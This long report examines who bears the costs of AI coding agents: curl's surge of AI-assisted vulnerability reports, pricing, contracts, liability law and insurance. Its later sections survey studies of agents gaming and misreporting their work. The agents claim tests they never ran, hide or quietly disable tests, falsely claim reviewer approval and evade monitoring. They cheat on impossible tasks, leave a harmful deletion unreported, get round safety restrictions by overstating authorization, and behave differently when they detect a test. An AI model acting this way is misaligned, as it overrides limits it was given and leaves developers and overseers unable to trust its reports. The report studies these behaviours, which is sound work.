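The workload grew even as false reports almost disappeared. *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that made-up reports have been practically gone since the spring, and that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI to some extent. These reports are typically accurate, though far too long. By May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day on average, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (2026). In October, about ten a day arrived for a stretch, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026).

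According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. That makes sense because a reader can quickly dismiss an invented function, but has to work out whether an attacker could use a real oddity in the code. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours, enough to occupy two and a half people full time. Fixing a confirmed problem usually takes less time than assessing a report.

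Maintainers can be left to check the results even when they ask for help. The curl project signed up in October for an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. On November 5 the team received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the team's verdicts on them.

| Verdict by curl's maintainers | Reports |
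|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The wrong report had the problem backward, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports pointed to something real, which is a good result for a search of heavily examined code. The main error was mislabeling findings as vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with that label for only one in nine, partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

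Confirming that a curl bug is a vulnerability creates more work, because the project must publish an advisory and everyone who distributes curl may have to act on it. The project can't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because someone else can then register them in the international catalog.

Anthropic supplied the computing power, some test programs that reproduced the bugs, and some proposed patches. Curl's maintainers split the findings into separate reports, judged each one and wrote most of the fixes. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still open. Stenberg mentions no payment for this work in his post. He was glad to have the bugs reported, but said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

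Some of this effort makes curl safer for its users, and Stenberg argues that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave those users exposed. A few of the maintainers also sell support for curl, so they have a commercial reason to keep it secure. But only a handful of people do the assessment, while the benefit is spread over billions of installations. In October, Stenberg described all the key members of this group as strained and overloaded.

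### Cheap to send, costly to judge

At both software companies and open-source projects, agents greatly reduce the effort of producing a plausible submission, but the recipient still has to check whether it is correct and worth having.

Suppose a security report takes eight hours to research and write, and an accepted one brings the sender money or reputation worth 20 hours of effort. Sending it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If an agent cuts the work to 15 minutes, that threshold falls to 1.25%. If the recipient needs three hours to judge each report, reports that are only just worth sending would take 7.5 hours of review for each one accepted without the agent, and 240 hours with it.

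Most senders aim higher than the bare minimum, and some care about the recipient's time. The calculation also fits curl's first problem better than its second. Once the reports became accurate, the team received more good ones than it could handle. A better agent can therefore reduce the time wasted on each submission and still increase the total burden, because more people find it worthwhile to submit.

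The remedies either make submitting work take more effort again or limit how much of the recipient's attention it can take up. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, respondents could name the two most helpful practices they had used or seen. The most popular, chosen by 27%, was expecting authors to review their own changes before asking anyone else, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. These are opinions, and nobody has yet tested whether either practice saves time overall. Enforcing self-review can also require more checking. One engineering manager asks everyone to run a review agent before submitting, then uses AI again to see whether they did.

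An employer can enforce such a rule, but open-source projects have to rely on what they can see or limit. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI. Stenberg introduced the cap after a steep rise in AI-assisted changes, some from people who he suspects don't understand what their agents wrote. The cap should have little effect on newcomers, who rarely have more than one change to offer, and inconvenience productive regulars more.

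Since October 26, curl has also asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Some of the burden of checking has therefore shifted to curl's users, who face a slightly higher risk.

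A study cited by Rahman and colleagues found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had written rules on AI. Of these 118, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose their use of AI. Some projects reject AI-generated changes altogether. An honest contributor can comply with a disclosure rule in one sentence, but doing so can bring extra scrutiny that someone who doesn't disclose may escape.

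Newcomers have the most to lose from stricter screening because they have no track record. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects in which the merge rate for one-time contributors' changes was 18% lower than the researchers estimated it would otherwise have been. This could be because the changes got worse or because maintainers became warier, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

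A project that turned these people away would lose little code in the short run. An older study, also cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that casual contributors made up almost half of all contributors to popular projects but made only 1.7% of commits. The loss would come later, if fewer of them stayed to become maintainers. In another study, about 30% of people whose changes a project had not accepted said the experience demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again.

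The reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not want to reject newcomers' AI-written changes outright. They cared less about reputation alone than about how a newcomer took part in the review, for example by answering questions and testing the change beyond the automatic checks. A beginner who understands the code can satisfy such reviewers without a long track record, but the maintainer has to spend time on the conversation to learn whether the beginner understands it.

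## What prices, contracts and liability law make each party pay

A maintainer who spends three hours on a stranger's faulty submission can't bill anyone for the time. A company that buys an agent has a contract with the vendor and could in principle recover money when the agent's work is wrong, but in practice it recovers very little. The law protects consumers who are hurt by faulty software more than it protects the businesses that pay to check it.

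### Paying for attempts

Until this summer, GitHub covered much of the cost of Copilot's failed attempts. A quick question and an agent session of several hours could cost the customer the same, which GitHub (2026) called unsustainable. Since June 1, Copilot customers have paid by the token, except for individuals on annual plans, who keep the old pricing until their plans expire. A $10 monthly subscription includes $10 of credits, and an organization that uses up its credits can pay for more or stop.

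The announcement makes no exception for failed attempts. Copilot's code reviews also use credits, plus paid minutes on GitHub's servers. A developer whose agent produces a bad change may therefore pay for the attempt, the AI review that finds the fault, and the next attempt.

A refund for failed attempts can still leave the customer with most of the loss. In the discount-code example, briefing the agent and checking its attempt take 40 minutes of a developer's time, which cost about $67 at $100 an hour. The company that ordered its engineers to double their output spent about $19 on tokens per pull request. If a failed attempt costs that much, a full refund would return $19 of a total loss of about $86. No common pricing model covers the developer's time.

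### Paying for results

Some vendors charge only when the agent succeeds, so the definition of success matters. Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" in chat and email for its customer-service agent, Fin. The most familiar outcome is a resolution, meaning the customer asked for no further help after Fin's last answer.

| What the customer does | Does Intercom charge the business? |
|---|---|
| Confirms that the answer helped | Yes |
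| Leaves without replying to the answer | Yes |
| Leaves in frustration that Fin didn't detect | Yes |
| Asks for a person, then doesn't supply the details Fin is set to collect | Yes |
| Asks for a person and gets one | Usually not |
| Comes back to the same conversation for more help | Intercom removes the charge |

Intercom does charge when Fin hands a customer to a person as the last step of a procedure the business set up.

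Intercom counts a customer's silence as success, so the business also pays for some failures. Suppose Fin handles 100 conversations and solves 50 problems, while another 10 customers give up without saying so. Intercom charges $59.40 for 60 outcomes, or about $1.19 per problem solved. The business can look up every conversation it paid for and judge the answers itself, but then it also pays for the checking.

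Zendesk, a competitor, also waits for a period of silence (72 hours), then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent satisfied the request. This should catch some customers who gave up. But the model evaluates only the text of the conversation, so it may be unable to check whether a promised refund arrived. Amazon's marketplace for business software lists Zendesk's automated resolutions at $1.50 each.

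Charging by result moves the cost of failed attempts to the vendor. Rike and Buchanan's *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (2026) reports that Intercom priced Fin at $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21, a planned loss of 22 cents. Fin later became profitable. Rike and Buchanan also cite a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products charged by result, up from 18% six months earlier. OpenAI now offers this pricing to some major customers for tasks such as customer support, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

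Code would be harder to sell this way. A customer with an unsolved problem often comes back within days, but a fault in code can stay hidden for months. The vendor could charge for each merged pull request, since merges are easy to count. But by then the customer's reviewers have done their work, and a change they merged without reading would count as a success.

Even a good definition of success determines only what the buyer pays for the attempt. If Fin promises a customer a refund that the shop doesn't owe, and the customer leaves happy, the shop pays $0.99 for the answer and may also have to pay the refund.

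### Who has to check, according to the contracts

Vendors' contracts make customers responsible for checking output. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use, require customers to evaluate whether output suits their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before they use or share it. OpenAI's business agreement, published in May 2025, makes the customer "solely responsible" for using the output and for judging its accuracy. GitHub requires individual users to review, test and validate output before use, while businesses that buy Copilot sign separate terms.

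Agents can also do damage before anyone has output to read. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, and for "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". Many of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often approved agent actions without looking closely. Under terms like these, such a developer would have trouble blaming the vendor for what the agent did next.

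None of the three vendors promises that the work will be right. Anthropic and GitHub provide output "as is". In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants only that the service will substantially match its documentation, which an agent can do and still write a broken discount-code check.

### What a customer could recover

Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar limit, except in cases of gross negligence (extreme carelessness) or deliberate misconduct.

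For a large customer, establishing grounds for a claim and recovering excluded losses may be bigger obstacles than this limit. Suppose a firm has 100 developers and spends $856 a month on agents for each, as the company with the doubling order did in April. Its fees over a year come to about $1.03 million. An incident that takes 4,000 hours to repair would cost $400,000 at $100 an hour, well under the limit. But the firm would need grounds for a claim, and the vendor hasn't promised that the code works. Anthropic also excludes lost profits, lost revenue and lost data, which are often the largest part of the damage. A freelancer who pays $100 a month faces the same two obstacles and a limit of $1,200.

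The limits are tighter for products still in testing. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for a beta service at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. If these terms apply to Claude Ship, which is still in beta, a customer who lets it approve changes takes on almost all the risk of a bad merge.

Contracts can also require customers to indemnify an AI provider, which means covering its costs if a third party makes a claim against it. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications they build with its services. If a shopper sued OpenAI over a faulty online shop that Codex had helped to write, OpenAI could require the shop's developer to cover its costs. GitHub's terms for individuals contain a similar promise about output that users build into their products. Anthropic asks for less, since its customers indemnify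 it for claims about the data they supply and about prohibited uses, but not for faulty output in general.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes with business customers to binding arbitration, which is usually private. A lack of published rulings is therefore weak evidence that customers have had no losses.

### Why vendors cover copyright claims but not faulty work

Vendors accept much more risk over copyright. If someone claims that Claude's output or training data infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic will defend a paying business customer and cover the resulting judgment. The 12-month limit doesn't apply. OpenAI gives its business customers a similar indemnity, also without a limit.

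These promises have exceptions that matter for code. OpenAI's indemnity doesn't apply where the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere, and programmers routinely do both. Read literally, this exception would exclude most agent-written code used in real projects, though a court or arbitrator might read it more narrowly. Anthropic's exception is milder, excluding a claim only to the extent that it arises from the modification or combination.

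Indemnities often don't cover beta products. Anthropic isn't obliged to provide an indemnity for them, and OpenAI excludes them. But GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) extended its larger customers' protection to pre-release software and its output, without the usual limit on liability. Individual users didn't get this.

The contracts don't explain why vendors accept one risk and refuse the other, but some reasons are likely. A vendor chooses its training data, and copyright owners may well sue it anyway, so it can defend many customers with the same arguments. It also pays only after a judgment or a settlement it has approved. Such claims are presumably rare, and promising to handle them removes an objection a customer's lawyers might raise.

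Faulty code is common, and the damage it causes depends on how the customer uses it. The same mistake might cost nothing on a hobby site and millions in a payment system. The customer also decides how carefully to review the code. If the vendor paid for every failure, some customers would stop reviewing, and the vendor would have to investigate each incident to learn whether its agent had caused it.

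This is a reasonable argument against unlimited cover, but a weaker one against any cover at all. A vendor could offer a modest fixed payment for a narrow kind of failure that is easy to prove, such as an agent reporting that the tests passed when it never ran them. The vendor often has the session log, so it could check such a claim with little effort.

### Product liability in the European Union

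People who never signed a vendor's contract may still have a legal claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. If a country misses that deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company directly under the directive, although courts must still interpret existing national law to match it where they can.

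Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Claims can't cover property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes.

| Loss | Claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Faulty software in a car charger burns down a family's home | Yes, against the charger's manufacturer |
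| A defective agent destroys someone's family photos | Probably, against the company that supplied the agent |
| An agent deletes a company's customer database | No |
| A web shop loses a day's sales | No |
| An engineer spends a week checking and repairing an agent's code | No |

The last two are purely financial losses, which the directive leaves to contracts and other national law. It therefore doesn't cover the main costs in calculations about agents, such as review time, rework and lost business.

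If an agent wrote the charger's faulty software, the family's claim against the agent's vendor would be much less certain than its claim against the manufacturer. The directive's preamble says information is not a product, and gives "the mere source code of software" as an example. The vendor could argue that it supplied only source code, which the manufacturer chose to build into a charger. The family photos are a different case because the agent itself did the damage.

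The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. A company's review records, including records of changes it merged unread, could therefore matter in court. A contract can't take these rights away from the injured person, though the companies involved may still argue over who finally pays.

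The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove.

### Security duties and open source

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) requires some checking of most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess security risks, choose components carefully, and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Most of these duties begin on December 11, 2027. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

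These duties are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code, so a manufacturer that saves money by using agents still has to do the security work. The largest fines reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to the state, so the act doesn't compensate customers for a breach. The act generally doesn't cover services that run only on a company's own servers, such as an ordinary web shop.

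Both laws exempt open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer whose project contains a flaw isn't liable as a manufacturer, but a company that builds the project into a commercial product is responsible for it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, organizations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties and face no fines.

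The act may give maintainers some help, because a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. But it doesn't require anyone to pay for the hours a maintainer spends assessing the report, which at curl is usually a larger job than writing the fix.

### The position in the United States

In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter of state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead in a case about a teenager's death. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether the company was liable.

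It would do little to help a business with a broken web shop. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer whose only loss is financial generally can't sue for negligence or a defective product, and has to rely on the contract instead. The details vary between states, but the buyer usually has to rely on the vendor's terms.

Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a California civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it wasn't careless or that something else caused the loss. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defective designs.

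When an ordinary customer relies on wrong information from a company's AI, the company tends to pay, as a small Canadian case shows. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. He didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot to get his money.

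### What insurance covers

A business can insure against some of the risk, but the usual policies don't suit faulty code very well. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damaged property. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to these policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts insurance forms. A policy with such an exclusion might not cover an injury caused by a fault in agent-written code.

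A client's financial loss would normally come under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers clients' claims that a firm did its work badly. Whether it covers an agent's mistakes depends on the policy. Even with a generous policy, the firm still pays for its own reviews and most of its rework.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first assesses how well the AI system works and may pay if the system's performance drops. In an example reported by the Financial Times, the policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

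Under a policy of this kind, the buyer still bears the cost of the agent's ordinary errors. If an insurer finds that a coding agent produces usable work 70% of the time, it expects three attempts in ten to fail and won't pay for them. It might pay if the success rate fell to 60% after an update. The policy protects a firm against an agent that gets worse, but the firm still has to check all the work.

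### Where each cost ends up

A developer who can't recover a cost from the vendor may be able to pass it on to her customers by raising her prices, but a volunteer maintainer who doesn't charge for the work can't. How much the developer can pass on depends on her competitors. If they all use agents and have similar review costs, customers will probably pay part of the cost, but if only her agent is unreliable, she will find it hard to charge more.

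| Cost | Who pays first | Can they pass it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing and checking | The developer | To her customers through prices, but not to the vendor |
| Failed attempts, priced by the token | The developer | To her customers through prices |
| Failed attempts, priced by the result | The vendor | To its customers through the price of successful results |
| Peer review at a company | The reviewer's employer | To its customers through prices |
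| Peer review in a volunteer project | The maintainer | Rarely, except by making contributors do more of the checking |
| Rework | The developer, or whoever looks after the code later | To a client if the contract allows it, otherwise through prices |
| A business's losses from a defect | The business | Sometimes to its software supplier or an insurer, rarely to the agent's vendor |
| Injury, or loss of private property or data | The person harmed | In the EU, to the manufacturer of the defective product |
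| Copyright claims over output | The developer | Often to the vendor, with exceptions for modified or combined code |

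## Tests of whether agents report their own work truthfully

Because the contracts leave checking to the customer, she saves time if she can rely on the agent's own account of its work. In the discount-code example, the developer spends 30 minutes checking each attempt, including the 30% she then throws away. If the agent reliably reported those failures, she could skip checking them and save an average of nine minutes per task, even if she still checked everything the agent called finished. She would save more if the agent also accurately reported what it had tested.

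Without such a report, reviewers have to rebuild the evidence themselves. Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate an agent's claims from evidence a person has validated. This separation would matter less if the claims were dependable.

### Four faults in a report

An honest agent accurately reports what it did and what it left undone, untested or uncertain. A report can fall short of this standard in four ways.

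| Fault | In the discount-code fix | Dishonesty or error? |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming work that was not done | The report lists a test with last year's codes that the agent never ran | Dishonesty, unless the agent lost track of its own session |
| Hiding a failed or skipped test | One test failed, and the report leaves it out | Dishonesty by omission |
| Satisfying a test without solving the task | The supplied tests pass, but the shop still accepts other expired codes | Dishonesty if the agent's own reasoning shows that it took a shortcut and the report calls it a fix, otherwise error |
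| Being confidently wrong | The report states that the fix works in every time zone, and it doesn't | Error |

In the table, a report counts as dishonest if it contradicts information the agent had during the session, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a language model can intend to deceive. Anthropic uses a wider definition. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an honest model asserts only what it believes to be true, expresses suitable uncertainty, and doesn't create false impressions through framing or omission. Under that definition, being confidently wrong is also a failure of honesty.

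The MASK benchmark is designed to measure dishonesty separately from error. It records what a model answers when the model has no reason to mislead, then puts the model under pressure to answer differently. Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty and the earlier Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%. A sincerely mistaken model can still score well, so a high score doesn't mean its reports are correct.

A developer can find an invented or hidden test by comparing the report with the session log, which software can do cheaply, but the log won't help with an error that the agent never noticed.

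### Failures that raise no alarm

In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) measured how many such errors remain when an agent can test its own work. They gave six major models 40 tasks in three languages used for statistics. The models worked both as chatbots, which only wrote the code, and as agents, which could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop.

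Success rose from 84% to 97%, and most of the gain came from letting the chatbot revise its script. The agent removed almost all loud failures, in which the script doesn't run or doesn't return every result, but only about half of the silent failures, in which the script runs but returns a wrong value. For 1,000 scripts, these figures imply roughly the following:

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
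| Correct | 840 | 970 |
| Loud failures | 100 | Almost none |
| Silent failures | 60 | 30 |

A script that runs cleanly is more trustworthy when it comes from the agent, since about one in 33 of the agent's clean scripts is wrong, compared with one in 15 of the chatbot's. But a person checking the agent's clean scripts has to read about twice as many to find each error, and few of the agent's failures are obvious when a script runs.

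The agent's runs cost 3.4 times as much as the chatbot's. Each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model, which is less than the cost of a minute of a developer's time at $100 an hour. Running the code is clearly worth that, but Galiani and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to check code that seems to work.

A silent failure becomes a false report only if the agent presents the value as verified. Even then, the agent may have made an honest mistake, because its only evidence was a run without errors.

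### What descriptions claim and what the code does

Reviewers usually see a pull request's description before the code. In early 2026, researchers compared the descriptions of 23,247 agent-written pull requests with the code changes and found a serious mismatch in 406 of them, or 1.7%. The most common problem, in 45% of the mismatches, was that the description claimed changes the code didn't contain. The researchers labeled only 974 pull requests by hand, so the true share is uncertain.

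Projects accepted 28% of the pull requests whose descriptions seriously mismatched their changes, compared with 80% of the others. When they accepted a mismatched one, merging took about 56 hours, compared with 16 for the others. A wrong description therefore didn't usually get bad work through quickly. Reviewers may have noticed the false descriptions and lost patience, or the mismatched changes may have been worse.

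A description can match the code and still misstate what happened during the work, for example whether the tests ran. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their change. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them.

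If 2% of sessions include a severe case, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would encounter one a week. That is rare enough for her to get used to believing the reports. A false claim of approval is especially harmful in a team that lets AI reviewers approve changes, because a person might never look at the change afterward.

*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes similar faults in Anthropic's own use of Claude Mythos 5. The company's analysis of 886 internal sessions identified six recurring kinds of failure, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Skipping a check is a fault in the work, but it leads to a false report if the developer reads "done" as "done and checked". A guess presented as fact is harder to classify, because the claim may be true even though the agent overstated how well it knew this.

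### Tests that leave out the real system

A truthful statement that all tests passed gives little assurance if the tests check very little. Programmers often replace part of a system with a stand-in, called a mock, so that a test runs quickly and gives the same result every time. A test of the discount-code fix might replace the shop's database with a mock that returns an expiry date in a certain format. If the real database uses another format, the test passes and the shop still accepts expired codes.

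*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analyzed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects that had set up a coding agent. Of these commits, 48,563 carried a visible mark of an agent.

| | Agents | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that add or change tests | 23% | 13% |
| Test commits that add a mock | 36% | 26% |

Agents therefore worked on tests more often, and a larger share of that work added mocks. Multiplying the two rows shows that about 8% of all agent commits added mocks, compared with about 3% of non-agent commits. Much of the difference comes from agents writing more tests, which is usually good.

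The study can't fully answer the question in its title, whether agents overuse mocks. It detects mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake" in the names programmers give to parts of the code. In a manual check, this was right for 94 of 100 commits, but it doesn't show whether a particular mock was a bad idea. For example, a test that would otherwise charge a real credit card should use one. The commits not marked as AI-written may also include some AI-written code, which would make the real difference between the two groups larger or smaller, depending on what that code looks like.

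Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks, which stand in for real components, may be easier for agents to generate but less effective at checking how the real parts work together. They recommend putting rules on mocking in the instruction files that agents read. A developer can also ask for one line in the agent's report listing what the tests replaced, so she knows which parts still need a test against the real system.

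### Tasks with no honest solution

Severe cases are rare in field data, and researchers have to search thousands of sessions to find them. They can collect cases faster by giving agents tasks that can't be completed honestly. One way is to alter the tests for an ordinary programming task so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions will fail the tests, so an agent that passes must have broken the instructions. The right response is to stop and report the contradiction.

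Anthropic runs a similar test with impossible coding problems. *Section 4a*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the share of problems on which each model took a shortcut to a passing result. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports tests of a new model's abilities and safety.)

| Model | No warning | With an instruction against shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
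| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have used only 40 problems. If it did, the two models' results in the first column differ by three problems. Both models are now old. The instruction made more difference to the newer one, but didn't stop it.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. According to *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial* (2026), METR recorded its highest rate of benchmark cheating so far that summer, in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the default model in Codex.

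The best recent figures are much lower. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a tracker, launched in December by the safety company Gray Swan, that runs models through 25 scenarios and counts how often they game the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each did so in 4.1% of cases and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

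Each of the 25 scenarios is 4% of the total, so a single scenario could explain a difference of a few points between two models, but not the gap between 4% and 63%. The tracker also counts harmful shortcuts that aren't false reports. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The deletion was a harmful shortcut, and failing to report it was a separate reporting fault.

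Another set of tests gave different results for the same two Claude models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. At first Fable seemed to be doing even better, because some of the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grader errors. A closer reading showed that Fable had misdescribed its solutions in those runs, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. peralice calls the results very tentative and, after a further test, judged that Fable overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. The episode still shows that a false report can mislead a reviewer who is looking for one.

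### Shortcut or misunderstanding

Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program as a test of "your ability". Astra used outside help in all 20 games and never mentioned it in its final report. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help. Astra played five further games without outside help and lost.

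Five games is a small sample, but the change from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is too large to be chance. It supports Hoang's argument that the model could reasonably have read the original wording as allowing help. Even so, the model should have disclosed the help in its report. An accountant who uses a calculator on a test of mental arithmetic should mention it, even if nobody told her not to use one. A developer can make such misreadings less likely by writing clearer instructions, but that raises the cost of briefing. If the model disclosed any help it used, she wouldn't have to foresee every misreading.

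Hidden tests can show that an agent's program is incomplete, but not whether the cause is a bug or a deliberate exploit. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set agents 30 large programming tasks, with some tests visible and others held back. Every leading model passed nearly all the visible tests but systematically failed hidden ones that simulated real use. The causes ranged from subtle bugs to deliberate exploits.

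A reviewer can learn more by reading the session. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at recognizing clear cases of test-gaming, and that adding hidden tests improved detection very little. It also reported explicit gaming by the versions of Codex and Claude Code available in 2025. In ambiguous cases, a person still has to decide what the instructions meant.

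### What the developers report about their own models

System cards contain the figures closest to a rate of false reports, though vendors choose the tests and don't all publish the same ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

That is a 14-fold improvement on one test. The 65% rate suggests that the test uses situations that tend to produce false summaries, so neither number describes ordinary use. Sonnet 4.6 was also smaller than Fable 5, so part of the difference may come from size rather than better honesty training.

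In its card for the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task, but describes it as slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behavior overall. In rare cases during internal use, the model worked around safety restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to turn into a rate of false reports. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports about half as many higher-severity flags for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol over 54,000 Codex tasks, but a flag doesn't have to involve a false report. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complain that the Astra card barely describes OpenAI's internal hallucination test and omits the number of questions.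 Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate the test's margin of error.

The cards also cover cases where a model is confidently wrong, though usually outside programming. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A coding agent with the same weakness might describe a routine patch as a complete solution without contradicting anything in its log.

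### When the model treats the task as a test

All of these figures are less certain because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. The rate fell to 7% after the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

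A developer's ordinary tasks don't include such a line, so the 34% figure is more relevant to her, at least for tasks like that one. If a model often infers that it is being tested even without the line, test results will understate how often it takes shortcuts in real work.

Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little to no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, in either direction. The scores can't be corrected for the effect until someone measures it. A week after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning to it that an absence of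 observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Records of real sessions have less of this problem, because the model is doing someone's actual work. But they are slower to collect, and someone has to judge each session without knowing the right answer beforehand.

### Rewarding admissions and doubt

Training can encourage false reports, because models learn from rewards. If a grader rewards success and can't detect every shortcut, a report that discloses a shortcut gets a lower reward than one that leaves it out. In late 2025, OpenAI published a method that removes this penalty. After its main answer, the model writes a second report, called a confession, which lists the instructions and how far it complied with each. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the main answer.

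Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point for the task and an honest confession earns another 0.5. A model that takes the shortcut gets 1.5 points if it confesses and 1 if it doesn't. If it also lost the task point by confessing, it would get 0.5 for confessing and 1 for not confessing.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, that means it failed to confess 22% of its violations, and if it did so in 60%, about 7%. OpenAI also found that the model often confessed before this training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

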